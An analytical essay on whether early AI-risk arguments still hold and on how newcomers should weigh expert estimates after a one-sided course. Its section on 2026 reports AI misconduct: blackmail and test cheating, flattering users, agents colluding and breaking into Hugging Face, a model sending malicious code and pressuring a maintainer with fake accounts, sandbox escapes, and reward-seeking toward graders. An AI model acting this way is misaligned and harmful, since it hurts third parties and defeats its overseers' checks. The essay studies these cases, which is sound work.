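By 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4 how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, and it would not suggest blowing the building up. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates three problems that people often confuse:

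| Problem | MIRI's earlier view | After GPT-4, in Barnett's view |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an AI to understand what people want | A superintelligence would do this easily | No change |
| Getting human values into a form that people can inspect and a machine can use | Hard | Much easier than MIRI thought |
| Getting an AI to care about those values | Hard | Still unsolved |

The middle row is the disputed one. Barnett argues that MIRI expected trouble there, quoting a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Because GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person and say which were which, Barnett thought MIRI's leaders should have become somewhat more optimistic.

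In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it, that its story isn't about an AI, and that he never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. The essay is about how much information has to get into an AI's preferences. In a comment he used 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure and said the essay doesn't rule out that people could supply them by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions. He thinks the hard part is getting a powerful AI to want what those answers describe.

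Each side is right about part of the history. MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that working out the intended goals wouldn't be enough, since the AI would also have to pursue them. But in the same agenda, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and proposed that AIs learn them instead. Language models have made this learning look far more achievable. One LessWrong reviewer found it implausible to deny that the 2007 story was a parable about AI, and many readers evidently read it that way.

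How much this should lower someone's estimate depends on why they were worried. Soares has said that choosing something worthwhile for an AI to pursue is less than 20% of the problem. If so, more than 80% would remain even if language models had solved that part completely. But a newcomer who read about genies and brooms in 2015, and worried mainly that an AI would take its orders too literally, now has much less reason for that worry.

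Barnett's supporters reply that language models can identify what people want and also usually do it. The writer Gwern Branwen offered a small counterexample. Every week for about a year, he asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it almost always wrote one that did, even though it could identify which words rhymed. An older model with much less training in following instructions could easily write unrhymed verse. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to rhyme when asked not to, but training had apparently made it do so. Branwen asked what the equivalent might be for human morality.

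The LessWrong post *Alignment is proven tractable* is optimistic, calling the progress on giving AIs values "categorically much better". It also describes language models as the easiest version of the problem because, without long-term memory, they only have to stay aligned until a conversation ends.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how closely an AI's values must match human values. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* considers an AI that lacks one human value, such as boredom. Grace compares this with saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, leaving out boredom is a mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people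 remembered the conclusion that value is fragile without revising it for deep learning.

This is the best single example of what the critics have in mind, a conclusion that people kept after the reason for it no longer applied. But Grace's comparison with faces is much less reassuring if AIs search hard for high scores than if they mostly imitate. An image generator produces typical faces, while an agent that searched for the image the generator would score highest as a face might find something that no person would recognise as one.

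### The case Yudkowsky and Soares make today

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument explicitly to deep learning. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". In this version, the makers grow the machine instead of designing it and don't know what its goals are, whereas the machine in the earlier version carried out a badly written goal with perfect accuracy.

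Soares explained the central analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat because it led them to eat well. Once people could invent new foods, the same taste led them to Oreos. Likewise, an AI's drives might produce helpful behaviour in training but very different behaviour once the AI can create options that training never covered. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's supplement, puts it more briefly: "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". Another page of the supplement adds that even if an AI had a good concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make it pursue that concept reliably.

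They also argue that people will have only one try. Engineers can test their methods while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work when it is strong enough to do so.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists real incidents as evidence, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users. It says these cases fit a theory of "alien drives".

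Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, dispute almost every part of this argument. They say the listed behaviours are distinctly human, and rare. They say the comparison with evolution fails because evolution can only adjust genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every part of the network. They suggest upbringing as a closer comparison, since children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too.

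They also doubt that people will get only one try. They expect AIs to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, the AIs are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, so people can notice problems and fix them. They point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them and fixing the faults.

The reply about human behaviour is weaker than it looks, because an AI's drives needn't be alien to be dangerous. A commenter on the essay observed that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. The argument about a middle stage is stronger, and it works if AI improves gradually enough and its faults stay visible along the way.

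Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, because misbehaviour by AIs would confirm the theory and good behaviour could be an act. They compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison partly assumes its conclusion, because we trust the co-worker after long experience of other people, and we have no experience of superintelligences. But it does show that, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn, doubts about good behaviour can't by themselves justify an estimate of catastrophe above 90%.

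In a 2023 reply to Sempere, Bensinger said that deep learning had on balance raised his estimate of catastrophe, mostly because it is "surprisingly opaque and indirect". He agreed that deep learning made it more likely that AI would stay at a roughly human level for a few years before going far beyond it, but he saw no specific way to use those years to prevent a disaster.

Opacity is a disadvantage, and the early writers had no reason to expect it. Still, a critic could object that the danger was first said to come from machines following their code exactly, and is now said to come from machines that have no such code. Yudkowsky taught in the Sequences that you can't expect evidence to move you in the same direction whatever it turns out to be. Suppose someone thought programmed AI and opaque AI equally likely, and would put the risk at 60% in the first case and 80% in the second. Their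 estimate before finding out should already have been 70%, and learning that AI is opaque should raise it only if learning that AI is programmed would have lowered it.

A LessWrong commenter noted that people had imagined machines displacing humanity as early as the 19th century. If the case for doom still rests mostly on the same reasons, details about deep learning can't be what makes doom probable. Another commenter replied that such abstract arguments could justify an estimate above 5% but not one above 50%, and that what we learn about real systems should move people up or down from there. This seems about right, and it means that anyone with a very high estimate needs evidence that the early texts couldn't have contained.

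### Who saw AI coming?

Many people in the community would answer that they have earned some trust because they took powerful AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Dylan Matthews makes this case from experience. He attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 as a Vox journalist and left afraid that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good. He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for the danger if it were real. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong and now trusts that community "much, much more". He works for Open Philanthropy, which has been renamed, so he has since joined the community he praises.

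The community's critics have also made embarrassing predictions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun said in 2024 that language models couldn't solve problems they hadn't been trained on.

The community has been better at predicting whether AI would matter than how it would develop. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Language models could understand English sentences by 2023, but they were nowhere near controlling the planet. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett suspects this is one reason MIRI thought it would be so hard to tell an AI what people want.

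In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo, who wrote the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, says that events have also vindicated Christiano's prediction of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first expected. This matters more than an ordinary missed forecast because the idea of a sudden takeoff supported the claims that one AI could dominate the world and that people would get no second chance.

People can also be right about AI's importance and wrong about its danger. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that aeroplanes would change the world and still been very wrong about how often they would crash. Matthews himself says his mistake was to dismiss the subject, and that the people who took it seriously disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

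Ngo's retrospective supports both sides of this argument. In its first part, he calls the early rationalist community a "beacon of intellectual clarity" and especially credits it with the idea that a system which learns might acquire goals different from those its makers trained it for. That idea doesn't depend on AI resembling AIXI or being coded by hand, and Ngo thinks it is now hard to appreciate how new it was. But he also says rationalists treated informal, abstract arguments about risk as far more decisive than they were, partly because they felt so strongly about saving the world.

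Ngo's sharpest criticism is of a later habit he calls "pragmatic alignment", which is accepting almost any argument that building more capable AI would help make AI safe. Researchers who cared about alignment helped develop training from human feedback and worked on WebGPT, a web-browsing model that became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo objects that people who set out to advance safety faster than capabilities did the reverse, and that almost nobody held them to account. He doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he takes no position on whether AI will go well.

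If he is right, the early texts led some of the people who took up their concerns to build the kind of AI that the texts didn't describe. The dispute about pessimism leaves out this effect.

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, gave a fairly hopeful account in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures. Researchers had seen no very significant scheming or collusion, so they could use models to monitor one another, which Barak considered perhaps the best news so far. But he also wrote that dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) remained unsolved, and that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to keep up with the stakes.

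A worse case of collusion soon followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

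This supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought information and allies because these were useful, without being told to. It also counts against the idea that commercial AI will stay near the thermostat end of Grace's spectrum. It offers little support for the old picture of a single mind that wants the whole universe, because there were many agents and their apparent aim was narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the failure came to light and outsiders investigated it, but the agents had reached a real company's systems before they had shown that they could behave safely.

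A test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month bears on the difference between knowing and caring. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In the institute's later replays of the scenario, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

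Yudkowsky has argued for years that an AI could understand what people want and still not act on it, and here a model did something very similar. The case does not support the older fear that an AI would misunderstand its instructions. However, the institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in the same scenario.

Other results for newer models also look good at first. In one set of tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Barnett and his co-authors would predict a fall that large within months, since they expect developers to find and fix faults.

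But newer models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This isn't evidence of a treacherous turn, because a model can suspect a test and still behave the same way outside it. But it does make a good test result less informative, as Bostrom argued.

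In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied how training changes what a model aims for. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

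Both camps can find some support in this result. It fits Yudkowsky's warning to Hibbard that a machine might pursue the measure of success instead of the success itself. It also makes Pope's advice about rewards seem harder to follow, since a model that cares about the grader will behave well only where the grader can see. But people could have predicted the direction of the change from the training, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's eventual preferences are practically impossible to predict. The researchers also planted the conflicting beliefs and used models without safety training, so the experiment is better evidence of which way training pushes models than of how far it has pushed the ones people use.

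Christiano based a much stronger warning on the same kind of problem. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

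Christiano's argument doesn't depend on a badly programmed goal or on an AI that rewrites its own code overnight. He helped develop training from human feedback, and he argued for a slower takeoff when Yudkowsky expected a sudden one. His warning is therefore good evidence against the idea that today's pessimism is only a leftover from the 2000s. However, he has been active on LessWrong since 2010, so he met the early arguments long before he had any evidence from modern systems.

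Christiano's reason for worrying is easier to test than most of the earlier ones. Researchers can repeat experiments like Højmark's on each new generation of models, whereas three years without a takeover wouldn't refute a forecast of "high risk". If longer training stopped making models side with the grader, even when nothing indicated that they were being tested, his main reason for alarm would be much weaker.

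## Does learning a belief from a one-sided source count against it?

People can learn a true conclusion from a one-sided source. Christiano read the early arguments long before he worked on modern AI, and a critic could say that this is why he finds the recent evidence so alarming. His forecast could still be correct even if the critic is right. But a newcomer who realises that a different reading list would have left them unworried may well feel less sure. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, which are influences that affect what someone believes but have no bearing on whether it is true.

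### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a well-known example in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that there was such a distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully and rejected them. But he noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was an accident. It disturbed him that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

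Cohen doesn't think a belief is irrational just because it depends on upbringing. Someone who grew up among flat-earthers would probably think the earth is flat, but people who think it is round can point to overwhelming evidence. He argues that holding on to such a belief is irrational when believers can't justifiably say their grounds are better than their opponents', and that this is true of a great many religious and political beliefs. He isn't sure the argument is sound, since people don't usually consider such beliefs irrational, but he can't easily see what is wrong with it.

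Cohen also rejects a defence that might tempt graduates of an AI safety course. Members of a community usually know a deeper case for its views than outsiders do, so they can fairly dismiss many attacks as superficial, as Cohen often did as a Marxist. He replies that the other community probably has an equally deep case. This is less certain for AI risk, since in 2023 Nielsen could find only a few short pieces by sceptics. A graduate therefore can't assume that a deep opposing case exists, though the lack of one wouldn't prove that none is possible.

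### When a different education is a reason for doubt

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is less troubled by where beliefs come from. According to *Epistemology of debunking* (2026), a handout for an ethics class, he thinks the link between people's beliefs and their graduate schools adds little to the fact that capable people disagree. Cohen could reply that he was lucky to attend the school that taught the truth. On this view, a newcomer with a high estimate should be troubled that many machine learning researchers and superforecasters give much lower ones, and this should be equally troubling whether or not the newcomer has taken a course.

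White also considers a test many people find natural, which is to ask whether you would hold a belief even if it were false. A newcomer who took Ngo's course in 2022 might have to say yes, because the readings would have been much the same whether or not advanced AI would turn out to be safe. But a general rule against such beliefs would exclude far too many. Suppose you have good evidence that Smith murdered Jones. If conspirators had framed Smith, you would have the same evidence and would still believe there was no conspiracy. Under the rule, you could never dismiss the conspiracy or, therefore, conclude that Smith did it.

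Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, avoids this problem by distinguishing errors that are merely possible from errors you have some reason to expect. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that half the participants saw subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. You can't reply that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky to be in the other half, because your judgement of the data is what is in doubt.

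Vavova's rule is to revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She thinks Cohen probably should have become less confident, because he considered Harvard and Oxford equally good and at least one of them must have been leading its students to the wrong view. He could have worried less if he had learned, for example, that Quine was very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was boring, since Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

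A newcomer who thought an AI safety course and a machine learning degree were equally good ways to learn about the risk would be in much the same position as Cohen. Brenner and colleagues found a modest bias in people who had read only one side of a legal dispute, which is a separate reason for doubt. That bias justifies lowering a high estimate somewhat but not abandoning it.

The newcomer might answer that the evidence is so loose that 5% and 30% are both reasonable estimates. Some philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. Vavova points out that even then, people can break their own standards without noticing. A reader may be doing this if they accept an analogy as evidence of danger but demand an experiment as evidence of safety.

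Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A person in such a case has reason to investigate. Most people who have taken a single course are probably in this position, and they can read one of the better sceptical essays in an evening.

In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) think a belief's origins matter more directly than White does, because a challenge to those origins prompts people to ask whether they were indoctrinated. A one-sided reading list isn't enough to count as indoctrination under the definition in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, which requires teaching that treats seriously considering the alternatives as reprehensible. Ngo's discussion prompts invited some doubts, so his course doesn't fit the definition. A group that treated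 doubts about AI risk as a moral failing would fit it much better, even if its reading list included several sceptics.

### Checking an argument or adopting a number

Suppose two people finish the same course and both put the risk at 30%. One can restate the argument, say which step is weakest and explain what would change her mind. If she later learns that the organisers chose only pessimistic texts, she should suspect that she has missed some objections, but the premises she checked are no less plausible than before. The other adopted the number because several impressive people gave estimates of around 30%. He has only their testimony, so the strength of his evidence depends heavily on how the organisers chose them.

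Suppose the second person initially saw a 5% chance that the danger was real, and experts like these would be alarmed 90% of the time if it were and 30% of the time if it weren't. Their alarm should then triple his odds, raising his estimate to about 14%. But if the organisers would have found alarmed experts to quote either way, the quotations give him almost no evidence and he should stay near 5%.

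Most people partly follow the arguments and partly defer, and beginners are often right to defer. Even someone who has followed every step of an argument may defer when weighing it as a whole. A commenter in the debate about Yudkowsky's estimates suggested that people might read the arguments and then accept his overall judgement because of his status, his confidence, or his references to complicated models that he often doesn't explain.

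### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's forecasts

That debate began in June 2022, when Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the EA Forum. He was responding to Yudkowsky's public statements that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought some people were more frightened than they needed to be. He was especially concerned about new members of the community, who might defer to famous figures without knowing how much opinions varied.

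He argued that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time. He took the danger seriously himself, putting its probability this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer and has often warned against it. He based his argument mostly on Yudkowsky's past forecasts.

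| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would suddenly produce an AI that could remake the economy | Very likely wrong |
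| Early 2010s | Roughly a 50% chance of doom from AI | Much higher than his arguments justified |

The nanotechnology forecast is the most similar to Yudkowsky's later view of AI, since it too was an unusually confident prediction of imminent doom from a new technology. It is also the easiest to excuse, because he was only about 20. Garfinkel thought it still counted, because few people that age devote years to a danger they have predicted themselves.

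Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of wanting to correct something in the post. A list of someone's worst forecasts can show that the person is sometimes badly overconfident, but not how often, or whether others in the field would do better. Hanson, for instance, also judged poorly in the 2008 debate when he praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

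### What the commenters said

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but strongly disliked the post. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. He thought the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky was to decide which ideas to take seriously, not to copy his probabilities.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the probabilities matter a lot to people who have to make decisions now. If AI were 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction would make a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the risk from AI were 50%. Other commenters thought Yudkowsky's real estimate was closer to 95%, but even then preventing the pandemic would make a lasting difference in only one future in 20.

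Shah also pointed out that the choice of whom to trust affects what newcomers read. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, while he himself would give it more than 50%. Someone who doubled the weight they gave Yudkowsky might send twice as many newcomers down the "Eliezer track". Ngo thought that a compromise between worldviews would give Yudkowsky's view a share of the curriculum, at least for the most promising researchers. Organisers can therefore pass their deference on to newcomers, because they choose texts by people they trust and newcomers learn from those texts whom to trust.

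Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's confidence in a fast takeoff, arguing that the power of general intelligence and the many flaws of human thinking were reason enough to expect one. He also argued that people weren't simply deferring, because Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard. Another commenter asked how many people who shared Yudkowsky's views had read the long, poorly organised conversations Bensinger was referring to. Habryka noted that the only two examples that seemed to provide much evidence came from the same very early part of Yudkowsky's career.

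One commenter thought critics should pay more attention to Soares, who entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached very similar conclusions. Someone replied that this wasn't much independent evidence, because a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to become director of MIRI. A newcomer who treats the two men's estimates as separate evidence is probably counting some of the same evidence twice.

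Garfinkel later wrote that his main claim was "importantly under-supported" because he had not properly weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject. If he rewrote the post, he would either defend that claim at more length or present the post only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He would also explain how he found his examples, and he might drop one about "coherence arguments", which try to derive how an AI would behave from the mathematics of rational choice.

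But Garfinkel still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early. This seems right, and a newcomer can accept it along with Ngo's point about which ideas to take seriously.

For someone who mostly defers to others, small changes in how much they trust each person can greatly change their final estimate, for reasons unrelated to AI itself. If a newcomer's own estimate is 5% and Yudkowsky's is 95%, weighting the two equally gives 50%, while giving Yudkowsky's a tenth of the weight gives 14%.

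### The same test for optimists

Irrelevant influences affect optimists too. Many machine learning researchers have read little about AI safety, and someone who has spent a career building systems and fixing their faults may assume that people will fix the next fault too. Some of these researchers would probably be more worried if they had joined a safety group as students.

By Vavova's rule, the researchers should revise their estimates only if they have independent reason to think their background misleads them. Their employers' financial interests are one such reason, and the failed predictions of well-known sceptics are another. Ngo also argued, in the debate about Yudkowsky, that experts' views become much less coherent outside conventional study, and he gave machine learning researchers' views on AGI as an example.

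But a technical education also provides evidence. A researcher who has watched engineers repair hundreds of faults knows something that a reader of essays doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether experience with current systems is a good guide to superintelligence, and neither can settle that by assuming its own answer. Technical training can't be decisive in any case, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar backgrounds and reached very different conclusions.

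*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) considers how often we can justify keeping a belief by dismissing those who disagree as biased. One of its examples is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who kept his political views partly because he regarded his colleague Robert Nozick as biased. Either side in the AI debate could dismiss the other this way, since people at AI companies profit from building AI and many safety researchers have jobs that depend on AI being dangerous. A newcomer who discounts only one group's testimony because of such incentives has probably already picked a side.

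In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, part of the Sequences, Yudkowsky warns about people who use what they know about biases to attack anything they don't like. One of them, soon after learning about research on overconfidence, declared that you can't trust experts because experiments show how often they are wrong. A course that taught newcomers to debunk the Sequences could easily teach them the same habit.

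### What a course can do

Organisers could assign the strongest opposing text in the first week, before participants have formed an opinion. The evidence is indirect, since Brenner and colleagues found a benefit from reading both sides but not from reading them in a particular order. Organisers could ask a sceptic to choose the text, because organisers may otherwise pick one they already know how to answer. They should also avoid following it immediately with a rebuttal, since raising an objection and refuting it can persuade people of the original view more than leaving the objection out.

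Participants have limited time to read, so adding a sceptical text might mean dropping another. Organisers may worry more that promising people will find the sceptic convincing and leave. That would be a good decision if the sceptic is right, but otherwise the course will have lost some useful recruits, which someone who thinks the danger is urgent will consider serious.

Recording estimates before and after a course, as Kestin and Soares did for a talk, takes little effort. If organisers also assigned the readings at random, the records could give participants something like the email in Vavova's experiment. Suppose groups with the standard readings finish at 30% on average, while groups that also read the best opposing texts finish at 15%. Anyone in the first set of groups would then have a good reason to doubt their own estimate that didn't depend on any view about AI. However, writing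 down a number may anchor people to it, and a single small course is unlikely to reveal a modest effect. Anonymous answers would at least make people less likely to defend a number out of pride.

Participants could also practise arguing for the side they find less convincing, though there is little direct evidence that this helps either. Real debate barely changed estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but newcomers may be more flexible. Beginners who have to invent objections will often invent weak ones, so a better exercise might be to summarise "AI as Normal Technology" well enough that a reader couldn't tell the summary from one by a supporter. People in the community call this standard an ideological Turing test. The exercise takes time and needs a sceptic willing to judge the results. Some participants may only become better at arguing for what they already believe.

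Finally, a course could ask each participant for two estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, one based only on the arguments they understand and one that also accounts for other people's views. Hinton has publicly given both. Ngo warned that when people report only the second kind, others end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

Suppose Anna has studied the subject for years and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60%. Nine friends would each say 5% on their own, but they give Anna's view half the weight and report 32.5%. A newcomer who asks all ten hears an average of about 35%, although the average of their personal judgements is only 10.5%. Nine of them are partly repeating Anna, though all ten appear to have become worried independently.

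People can't separate the two numbers perfectly, because they forget where their opinions came from. A beginner's personal estimate may also be a poor guide, since it reflects only a few hours of thought. Organisers who collect both numbers should therefore advise participants to use the second for real decisions, such as whether to change careers, and to give the first when someone asks what they themselves think of the arguments.
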